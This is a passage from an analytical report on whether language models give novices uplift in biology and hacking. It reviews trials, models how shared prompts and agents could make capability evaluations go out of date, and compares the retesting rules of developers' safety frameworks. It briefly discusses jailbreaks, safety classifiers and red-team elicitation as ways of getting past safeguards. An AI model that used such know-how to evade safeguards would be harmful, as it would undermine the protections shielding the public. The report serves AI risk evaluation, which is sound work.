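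Models gave no measurable advantage on one long task in which the researchers gave every participant the most relevant scientific paper. Novices without models scored 58.2% and those with models 53.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where a model would have helped most. If they are right, uplift also depends on what people can already find without a model. A well-written public guide could make novices more capable and still reduce the measured uplift, because it would help both groups.

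### Novices did worse than the models alone

The researchers also ran the models without a human operator. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a broader test of research skills, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

On these tests, the researchers gave the models only the questions, without worked examples, so this shortfall doesn't measure the gap between novices and expert prompters. Many novices would have done better if they had pasted in the question and copied out the answer.

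The novices seem to have trusted the models too little. About 83% of the participants with models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Some of the shortfall may also come from hindsight, since the comparison is with whichever model turned out to be best, and the novices couldn't know in advance which one that was. Inexperience with AI doesn't fully explain the shortfall, because some participants had already worked in model evaluation or prompt engineering.

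On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, however, assisted novices matched the models' average of 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, they scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. But a few participants had found full questions from that exam online. Although the researchers then ended data collection on it early, the result is still weak evidence that novices improve on the models.

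The shortfall partly supports the argument about shared know-how, because a tip such as "give the model the whole question and don't overrule it without a good reason" is easy to pass on and might have raised many of these scores. But on the molecular biology test, a novice who followed the tip would still have been wrong about half the time, without knowing which answers were wrong. Participants with models who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

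Jailbreaks would probably have added little, because 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. That figure is uncertain, because it comes from a language model's classification of participants' written comments. The same process found "LLM refusal" in the comments of 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, where they had no model to refuse them.

### In the laboratory

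The largest trial of physical work found much less uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About half came from biological fields, so many were novices in the laboratory but not in biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and assessors didn't know who had used a model.

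The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large benefit or a large disadvantage from having models. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

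Other results favoured the models. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone they had randomised. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people in the group with models reached the step. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which estimated that a novice with models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without them. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, was 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, but the data don't exclude the possibility that they slightly hindered novices or doubled their chance of success.

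Differences between the tasks probably explain why one study found a large effect and the other didn't. The first study required only a correct answer, whereas the second required participants to carry out long procedures and produce something that passed a test. This fits the distinction that Romero-Severson and colleagues draw between knowing what to do and being able to do it. Better models can't explain the difference in results, because both studies used models of about the same generation.

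### Was prompting skill missing?

Before random assignment, every participant in the laboratory trial took a four-hour course on using language models. It covered prompting, working with images and documents, and dealing with facts that models make up, but included no examples from the study's tasks. The group with models therefore had slightly more help than they would have had in a trial without training. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much difference it made.

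Between the second week and the eighth, people who used models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without models became more confident that models would have helped. The first group's view is better evidence because the second group was only guessing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models well may have required more prompting skill than participants had at the start or developed during the study. Some of the records fit this explanation. Participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

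Other records fit it less well. The researchers examined one task in detail and found that neither heavier use of models nor previous experience with them made a significant difference. In its own laboratory studies, however, AISI found that novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither result is conclusive, because nobody assigned the amount of use at random. Diligent people may ask more questions and also work more carefully, but people who are struggling may ask more questions too. The amount of use is also a bad measure of skill, because someone can send hundreds of poor prompts.

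The models themselves may have been the problem, because they often gave wrong information about which materials to use on the task that depended most on design. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate. A better prompt might have prevented some of these errors, but it could not have supplied facts that the model lacked. An expert would have been more likely to notice the errors.

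### Written plans and earlier trials

AISI's result for written work is close to that of Zhang and colleagues. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step instructions) for a laboratory procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). How many more people succeeded with models depends on the internet group's success rate. If that rate were 10%, an odds ratio of 4.7 would imply about 34% with models, and if it were 50%, about 82%. AISI confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols were feasible, but the people who wrote them may not have been able to carry them out.

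Earlier trials mostly found no clear uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares uplift studies from 2023 to 2026 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The earlier controlled studies it covers came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation RAND.

| Study | Participants | Models | Result |
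|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Models from summer 2023 | No significant uplift (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025, laboratory | 8 people | Claude, version unspecified | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025, planning | 8 to 10 per group | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2.53 times with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |

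Most of these studies were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and several included experts. Studies with older models had null results, while those with models from 2025 had positive results in written work, as one would expect if the models had improved. This change isn't evidence that users learned from one another, because the models, tasks and participants all changed at the same time.

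In their own trial, however, Gupta and colleagues found no "material uplift" in biology, even though the work was written. They tested an unreleased model with 527 participants, 139 of them in biology, who wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with. Only the radiological plans met their criterion, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds after further safety work.

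Under their criterion, the model had to improve both plans that people wrote from scratch and plans they had already drafted without it. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons and amount to at least 10% of the rating scale. A model that only helped novices start a plan would not have counted, however much it helped. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on designing uplift trials, warns that such strict corrections can hide real risks, since overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. The biology result is therefore evidence against a large, consistent benefit from that model, but not against a smaller or less consistent one.

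The researchers also tried to balance the groups by AI experience. This kept differences in experience from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't show how much more an experienced user would have gained than an inexperienced one.

### What shared prompts and agents might change

The models in the laboratory trial ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so jailbreaks would probably have made little difference. The trial may therefore overstate how much help with biology novices can get from today's best-protected commercial models, unless they also find a working jailbreak.

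Participants could also read public forums but not post questions there. They therefore already had access to some shared know-how, though they may not have found any good prompts. A tested set of instructions might have helped them more than the freedom to search. Such instructions helped the agents in *SkillsBench*, although those agents worked only on a computer.

Agents would probably have helped novices the most. An agent could search databases, compare sources and check a design before a novice acted on it, which might have prevented some of the wrong requests for materials. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case or what models can do with additional scaffolding. The results are also more than a year old, and newer models may make fewer of these errors even without an agent.

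The manual work would remain. Participants had to handle small quantities precisely, keep their work free of contamination, operate unfamiliar equipment and judge by eye whether something looked right. A prompt can describe these skills, but people still have to practise them. Videos probably convey them better than text, which may be why participants valued YouTube so highly, but both groups could watch videos without using a model.

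Manual barriers aren't always as high as experts expect. The researchers had thought that one task would be hard to learn without a mentor, yet 55.3% of the internet-only group and 68.8% of the group with models completed it. Many participants evidently learned what they needed through eight weeks of unlimited attempts. The trial didn't test other barriers, because the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. A novice working alone would have to obtain these, and shared prompts don't provide them.

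Even with the manual skill and materials, a novice in a laboratory may not realise which instruction was wrong, much as the FortiGate attacker couldn't repair a plan that had failed. An agent can help with this only if it has information about what happened, which may be limited to the novice's description or a photograph. In hacking, the agent often receives the error message itself. Shared agents should therefore narrow the gap between novices and experts more in computer work than in laboratory work, though no trial has yet tested this directly.

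### The missing experiment

To test the third step of the argument, researchers would need to change only the know-how. They could randomly assign novices to use either a model alone or the same model with a package of publicly available prompts, instructions and agents. Both groups would work on the same harmless task with the same time and token budget, since otherwise the trial might measure the effect of spending more money on computation.

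Vaccaro and colleagues recommend much of what this would require, including comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They also advise researchers to vary the participants' training, the scaffolding and the amount of computation where possible. The AI-alone condition would show whether the package had made the novice more capable or the agent had simply done the work. Evaluators may worry equally about either result, but if the agent did the work, they could test the agent without recruiting people.

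The researchers could calculate transfer by adding a third group of people who are skilled at using AI but know as little about the subject as the novices, so that subject knowledge doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose 20% of novices succeed with plain access and 35% succeed with the package, while 60% of the skilled users succeed. The package then closes 15 of the 40 percentage points between novices and skilled users, a transfer of about 38%.

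The researchers would then repeat the trial, perhaps every six months, with new novices and an updated package but the same model. An open-weight model would suit this best, because its developer can't change or withdraw the researchers' copy. If the plain-access group improved between rounds, people would probably have picked up useful habits in everyday life before joining the trial. If only the group with the package improved, the shared know-how would have got better.

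This design would not measure how many novices find such a package on their own, because the researchers would hand it out. To measure that, they could add a group that had to find its own tools online, and ask all participants beforehand which ones they already used. The design would also provide little evidence about whether a package keeps working after a model update, because the model would stay fixed. Another group would have to use an old package with an updated model to test this.

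The main obstacle is the number of participants. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that a trial have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 225 people in each group to have that chance of distinguishing success rates of 20% and 35%. If the rates were 5% and 10%, closer to those for the core sequence in the laboratory trial, it would need about 715 in each group. Hong and colleagues had 77 people in their larger group, and their study took eight weeks of laboratory time.

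Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that trials with people are too slow to repeat for every new model. They propose using earlier trials to estimate how uplift changes with benchmark scores, then predicting uplift for new models from their scores alone. Unless evaluators also reran the benchmarks with the latest public agents, this method would not detect know-how spreading among users of an existing model, because the model's published scores would stay the same while its users improved. The first trial of shared know-how would therefore be most practical on a computer task such as repairing a broken server. Such a task takes hours instead of weeks, and far more than 5% of novices might complete it.

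## How quickly would an estimate based on untrained users go out of date?

Nobody has run such a trial, so there are no measured values for calculating how long an estimate lasts. A simple model can still show which quantities matter most. The one below is an illustration that doesn't come from the literature, and the numbers in the example are invented.

### The model

Suppose that evaluators test novices with a naive protocol, and that on the same day somebody publishes a useful package of prompts and tools. After t months, the average success rate among novices is

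p(t) = p₀ + k · s · F(t) · (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₀ is the success rate under the naive protocol, p₁ is the rate under expert elicitation, and p₁ − p₀ is the gap. Reach, F(t), is the share of novices who have the package after t months. Survival, s, is the share of the package that still works, and transfer, k, is how well novices use it compared with experts. Novices succeed as often as experts if F, s and k all equal 1, and they stay at p₀ if no novice has the package (F = 0).

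Reach needs a curve, because it changes with time. A common choice is the logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. The package spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt it:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

The midpoint, m, is the month by which half of all novices have the package, and r is the growth rate. If m is 12 months and r is 0.4 a month, fewer than 1% of novices have the package at the start, 8% after six months, 50% after 12 months and 92% after 18 months.

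### The lifetime of an estimate

Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time under the naive protocol, experts succeed 25% of the time, and the evaluators' level of concern is 10%. The lifetime of the estimate is the time until novices reach 10%. They have to gain 5 of the 20 percentage points that separate them from experts, so the estimate expires when k · s · F(t) reaches 0.25.

If the whole package keeps working and novices get everything an expert would from it (ks = 1), this happens after about 9 months, when a quarter of novices have it. If ks is 0.5, it happens after 12 months, when half of them have it. If ks is 0.2, it never happens, because novices' success rate levels off at 9% even when all of them have the package.

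Halving the value of the know-how therefore adds only three months to the estimate's lifetime, but reducing it to a fifth makes the estimate last indefinitely. The dividing line is at 0.25, and a value of 0.3 gives a lifetime of about 16 months. Researchers have hardly measured k or s for any dangerous task, so they often can't tell which side of the line a real case is on.

Survival can also fall suddenly. Suppose ks is 1 until month 12, when the developer's update cuts survival to 0.15, about as sharp a drop as the one that followed OpenAI's update of November 2023. Novices pass the 10% level in month 9, reach 15% by month 12, and then drop to 6.5%. They never get above 8% again unless somebody publishes a replacement. An evaluator who tested novices at the start and again in month 13 would miss the nearly three months when they were above 10%.

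A new model can make the estimate out of date immediately. If it raises p₀ to 10%, novices reach the level of concern on the day they get access, before any know-how has spread.

### From one novice to many

An increase in the success rate from 5% to 10% matters more when many people try. If 20 operators each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) to 88% (1 − 0.90²⁰).

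With 100 operators, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99% at both rates, but the expected number of successes still doubles, from 5 to 10. An evaluator would care most about whether anyone succeeds if the harm is a single catastrophic attack, and about how many people succeed if it is ordinary fraud.

But real attempts are correlated. People who have downloaded the same package may all fail because of the same mistake in it, or all succeed against the same weakness. If the 20 operators always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be only 5% or 10%. The true figure should lie between this and the independent case, and shared know-how probably pushes it towards the lower end by making novices more alike.

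### Is a year realistic?

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) used this kind of curve to describe how American farmers switched to hybrid seed. It summarised the switch in each area with three numbers: when it began, how fast it went and where it levelled off. A speed of 1.00 means that the share of land planted with hybrid corn rises from 12% to 88% in four years. The invented curve has a speed of 4.8, so it covers the same range in ten months.

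The spread of coding agents is a closer comparison, because people can copy software faster than farmers can change crops. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that 22% to 28% of established projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had adopted them by February 2026, barely a year after the main products appeared. *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis in early April and found a range of 26% to 33%. If adoption follows a logistic curve towards 100%, these two estimates imply a growth rate of about 0.15 a month, though this is a rough figure because they are only six weeks apart.

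The table shows how long the example estimate would last at each speed if reach started from the same point, just under 1%.

| Speed of spread | Growth rate per month | Lifetime if ks = 1 | Lifetime if ks = 0.5 | Lifetime if ks = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.4 | 9 months | 12 months | No limit |
| Coding agents in established projects | 0.15 | 25 months | 32 months | No limit |
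| Hybrid corn at a speed of 1.00 | 0.083 | 44 months | 58 months | No limit |

For novices, an estimate may go out of date in less than about two years, because newcomers have no old habits to change. Robbes and colleagues found agents in 72% to 76% of projects started after late August 2025, more than twice the share among established projects. Many of the new projects were themselves about AI agents, which probably raises the figure. But if new hackers behave like new projects, many will start with the latest tools, and reach will rise as they join even if existing hackers don't change their methods.

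The share of novices who eventually use the package matters as much as how quickly they take it up. By 1959, farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted nearly all their corn with hybrid seed, but in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota the share had levelled off at about 30% to 60%, because hybrids weren't profitable on poor land. The model assumes that every novice eventually gets the package. If only a fifth ever want it, novices in the example level off at 9% even when ks is 1.

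The survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* (Geroski, 1999) contrasts two explanations for S-shaped adoption curves. In *epidemic* models, people adopt a technology when they learn about it, so lack of information slows its spread. In *probit* models, people's goals and abilities differ, so the technology suits some earlier than others. If shared know-how spreads like an epidemic, hiding it should delay misuse. If the probit explanation is right, an easier or cheaper tool may attract novices who had ignored older ones they had known about for years. Because both processes produce an S-curve, its shape alone doesn't show which one is at work.

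### Why early data don't settle it

Evaluators can seldom calculate later spread from the first few months of data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data show how fast something is growing but contain little information about when growth will slow or where it will stop. One peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 put the eventual number of COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the number was already at least ten times as high.

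The example estimate has the same problem. Suppose a second curve has its midpoint at 8 months and levels off at 20% of novices. After three months, reach is 2.7% on the original curve and 2.4% on the second, a difference too small for any survey of hackers to detect. Yet if ks is 1, the estimate expires after 9 months on the original curve and never expires on the second.

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that curve-fitting programs often set the ceiling too low, and that noisier data make this worse. This error is unsafe in a risk assessment because a low ceiling makes an old estimate look as if it will stay accurate.

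### Novices are not all alike

The formula also treats novices as one group. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on the darknet forum Dread, up to January 2026. Generative AI was a common topic in communities that share tools, stolen data and methods, but rarely came up in those focused on forging documents, attacking banks and laundering money. About 72% of users contributed to only one stage of the fraud process. They may have read more widely than they posted, but a single figure for reach would still hide a large difference between groups.

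Such differences can make the formula wrong even when each average is right. Suppose that all of the package still works, and that transfer is 0.8 for half of novices and 0.2 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. When reach is 50%, the formula gives a success rate of 10%. But if the half with a transfer of 0.8 has the package, as seems likely for early adopters, the true average success rate is 13%. Novices would then pass the level of concern earlier than the formula predicts.

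Having a package also doesn't mean relying on it. Griliches notes that almost no farmer planted all of his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. A novice may likewise download a framework months before using it for anything serious, in which case downloads would rise sooner than the framework's effect.

### When experts improve too

So far, p₁ has stayed fixed, but experts keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning for such improvements typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01%, which means many people besides the developer can afford it.

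In the example's most reassuring result, with ks at 0.2, novices never reached 10%. But if the expert success rate rises by one point a month and novices keep getting a fifth of the larger advantage, novices reach 10% after about 14 months. An estimate that seems permanent may therefore hold only if experts stop improving.

Even then, novices may not catch up with experts, as in the earlier example of attacks on small businesses. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) studies a similar problem, the falling cost of training a model. It distinguishes an *access effect*, in which more actors can reach a given level of performance, from a *performance effect*, in which each actor gets better performance for the same money. The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020),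 which applied it to training data. In the 2023 paper's example, the largest investor builds a model with some new capability first. A smaller company and eventually an individual follow, but by then the largest investor is far ahead again.

This reasoning can apply to skill as well as money. Suppose every novice has the package, ks is 0.5, and better techniques have raised the expert success rate from 25% to 45%. Novices now succeed 25% of the time, as often as experts did at the start (the access effect), but experts are still 20 points ahead (the performance effect).

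In cybercrime, the performance effect seems to have been stronger at first. Hughes and colleagues found that until the end of 2025, AI coding tools mainly replaced copied code, error checking and cheat sheets for already skilled people. Their evidence predates ARTEX, which may have made access easier.

Experts can't stay ahead forever on a task they already complete almost every time. Pilz and colleagues call this a *performance ceiling* and cite programs that recognise handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. The firewalls with weak passwords are a similar case, though experts can move on to harder targets.

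### Separating better users from better models

The repeated trial described earlier would fix the model and vary the date of the know-how, which isolates the effect of newer prompts and tools. To isolate the effect of a better model, evaluators can fix the know-how and vary the model instead. Together, the two comparisons give four combinations of old and new models with old and new know-how.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) did something close to this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture in ten attempts, some using DALL-E 2 and others its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. They then ran each group's prompts on both models, all at the same time so that unannounced changes to a model couldn't distort the comparison. The table shows how much closer the images came to the target than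 those made by running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 2.

| | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run on DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) | 0.0020 (not significant) |
| Run on DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 | 0.0164 |

The total gain was modest, at 0.0164 on a similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Jahani and colleagues attribute about half of it to the model and half to the prompts, because the old prompts gained 0.0084 on the new model and the new prompts added about as much again. But the split depends on which change is counted first. On the old model, the new prompts added only 0.0020, or 12% of the total, which would leave 88% to the model. Much of the gain required both changes together, so that part can't be assigned to either one alone.

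Evaluators should therefore report all four results instead of a single split. Someone who keeps an old open-weight model can benefit only from know-how that works on that model, while someone who switches may gain from both the new model and the know-how. In the formula, a new model changes p₀ and p₁, and it may also change k and s, because prompts written for one model can work better or worse on another.

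The participants weren't expert prompters, and they improved by trial and error rather than by borrowing from a forum. Novices can therefore get better even when no shared prompts or tools reach them. Anthropic (2026) found a possible sign of this in conversations from February 2026. Conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier than for newer users, or 3 to 4 points more often after adjusting for the task and other factors. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded. Early users may also have been more capable from the start, and those who got poor results may have left.

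It is also unclear how such a gain would carry over to a hard task. Adding four percentage points to a p₀ of 5% would bring novices to 9%, almost at the level of concern. But Anthropic also describes the difference as a 10% higher success rate, and a relative increase of 10% would bring novices only to 5.5%. To measure this kind of learning, evaluators would have to test experienced and new users on the same dangerous task, with the same model and no shared package.

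## What do safety frameworks and rules now ask of evaluators?

AI developers use capability tests to decide whether a model needs stronger protections, and they publish the rules for that decision in safety frameworks. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A framework's exact wording may therefore decide whether a developer has to retest a model when its users become more skilled.

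### Whom the thresholds describe

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The framework defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) similarly refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) instead refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which could include a virologist with little money.

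These descriptions cover subject knowledge or resources, but not skill with AI. Someone with a basic technical background is still a novice by OpenAI's definition after downloading the best agent available. So the threshold stays the same as skill with AI spreads, even if an old test no longer shows whether a model has reached it. The definitions also affect who should take part in a trial. Many of the people with English or psychology backgrounds whom Zhang and colleagues tested probably knew less than the novices in these frameworks, so the study's results may understate what such novices could do.

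OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for cyberattacks without mentioning novices, and Anthropic's current table has no separate cyberattack threshold. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that help enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. Developers therefore base thresholds on novices' abilities mainly in biology and chemistry, where shared know-how can't replace manual skill, and not in hacking, where free agents have spread quickly. A cyber test can still go out of date as scaffolds improve.

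### Help compared with what?

OpenAI compares a model's help with what people could do using the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Under both baselines, a prompt or agent published later counts towards the model's contribution, because it is useless without a model.

In an ordinary uplift trial, the control group uses today's internet, so newer public guides can hide part of a model's contribution. The scientific paper may have had this effect in Zhang and colleagues' study. A baseline fixed in 2021 would avoid this, but researchers can't easily give a control group the internet as it was then.

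### How hard evaluators have to try

OpenAI's framework effectively rules out a naive protocol. It calls for evaluators to use the model's most capable settings, a version that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons, and "the best presently-available scaffolds", to approximate the high end of what attackers could get from the model. Google DeepMind says its evaluators "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that they also assess the systems people will probably build with the model. This wording takes more account of future systems than OpenAI's does, but "seek to" and "appropriate" leave open how much work is enough.

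*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) warns that outsiders may be able to cause real harm with a model even if Google DeepMind's own staff can't cause simulated harm with it, because "a bad actor may put in much more effort than we do". To compensate when testing safeguards, the paper proposes giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or weaker safeguards to attack. It acknowledges that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. So nobody can yet work out how much effort evaluators should put in from the level of risk a developer is willing to accept.

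This can be true even if Redwood Research is right that a large red team can outdo the lone terrorists it stands in for, because an amateur who downloads an agent also benefits from the work of everyone who built and tested it. Evaluators therefore have to match the best that the public will have produced by the time of an attack, which is much harder than outdoing one amateur.

Anthropic used to have the most detailed rule. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required its researchers to show that, with the resources of "realistic attackers", they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from a model. They had to consider scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and test versions without safety training. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 contains no such standard. Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the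 case for risk and to publish its evidence and reasoning. It says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. A naive test wouldn't clearly break this policy, though it would poorly support a claim that a model is safe.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, but Stelling and colleagues note that developers can sign it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, including the risk of making chemical or biological weapons accessible to a larger number of malicious actors. Signatories' evaluators have to match the relevant attackers' skill at elicitation and test the model with the scaffolds and tools they expect people to use with it. This requirement is close to Anthropic's former standard, and it applies to every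 company that signs the chapter.

### Room for later improvement

Even if evaluators use the best scaffold available, a better one can appear after the test. OpenAI acknowledges this and treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get from a model. It says it includes this uncertainty in its assessments but gives no figure for it.

Google DeepMind uses *alert thresholds*, which evaluators set low enough to give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. The gap between the two is a safety buffer that has to last until the next full assessment. If progress makes the buffer too small, evaluators may test more often or change the alert threshold. They may also move the threshold after a model has crossed it, if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. The framework doesn't specify the size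 of the buffer, so an outsider can't tell whether it is large enough to allow for a new agent coming into wide use.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a sixfold safety buffer, which the company replaced in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise figure. The 2025 version still left some room for later improvements and required informal forecasts of how much better widely available elicitation techniques would become before the next round of tests. The 2026 version dropped both. The EU code requires a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment and for the chance that evaluators failed to draw out the model's full capabilities, but it lets the developer choose the margin's size.

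Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes how companies set their thresholds, was 17%. Even a company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored only 39% in this area, lower than in any of the other three. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if a model's own capabilities stay the same.

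The scores measure companies' written commitments, so they may not reflect what their evaluators do. They also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Anthropic's newer version has no elicitation standard, so its score on that point might be lower today.

### A test in January and an agent in June

Suppose a model passes a naive test in January, and in June someone releases free agent software that gets much better results from the unchanged model. The table shows what would follow under each safety framework or rule.

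| Text | Is the naive test enough in January? | What follows in June? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | No | Left to judgement: OpenAI monitors new techniques and reassesses "as needed" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Probably not | Left to judgement: extra tests are optional unless there is a new model version |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Not ruled out | No rule about new techniques, but the next regular report must cover the model |
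| Anthropic, version 2.2 (no longer in force) | No | New assessment due in July, with or without the agent |
| EU code of practice | No | Reassessment required if the agent seriously undermines the earlier conclusion |

None of the three companies' current frameworks automatically requires a repeat test when a new public agent appears. OpenAI's firm triggers for testing include changes it makes itself, such as new frontier models, much more capable agents and significant changes in how it offers a model, like allowing fine-tuning. OpenAI also promises to monitor elicitation techniques, which covers the June agent, but it decides whether that agent makes a new test necessary.

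Google DeepMind lists "capability improvements after the risk assessment" among the things its staff may consider when they assess the risk that remains after safeguards. But this assessment is mandatory only for models that have reached one of the company's thresholds. A model that tested below them in January wouldn't require one, even though later improvements matter most for such a model, because its developer may have given it fewer safeguards. Google DeepMind's monitoring after release might still reveal the added risk.

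Every three to six months, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models, which gives it a regular chance to notice the June agent. The report must include evidence about each model's capabilities, but the policy doesn't require new tests each time, so Anthropic could cite the January result again.

Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter on this point, requiring a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used a time interval because it had no way to measure the improvements directly. The interval was originally three months, but Anthropic doubled it in 2024 after finding that frequent testing left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

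A calendar rule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a particular agent, but a scheduled test can fall just before an important release. With a six-month interval, a developer that tested a model in early January 2026 would have tested it again in early July, a few weeks before the release of ARTEX. The next test would have been due in January 2027, well after the FBI's warning. The EU code combines both approaches by requiring signatories to update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds and, for their most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions.

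Stelling and colleagues criticise phrases such as "as appropriate" because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise. "As needed" has the same weakness. Companies have a reason for such wording, since testing every new agent on GitHub would waste time. Many would add little, and METR found this with two commercial coding agents. But developers could rerun their automated tests with any agent that becomes popular, and reserve expensive trials with people for cases where the scores rise sharply. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have such automated tests for new models.

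If a developer follows the stricter rules, its January test won't be naive. The result will then be too low only by the amount that the June agent outperforms the best scaffold available in January. That difference is probably much smaller than the gap between a plain request and expert elicitation, so better initial testing reduces the need for a large correction later.

### Hosted models and released weights

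How a developer can respond to a new result depends on where the model runs. OpenAI describes three ways to stop malicious users of a dangerous model: making it resist harmful requests and jailbreaks, monitoring its use, and giving access only to trusted people. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten all three, and can withdraw the model if they fail. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that if it couldn't adequately protect a model, it would substitute a less capable one until it could.

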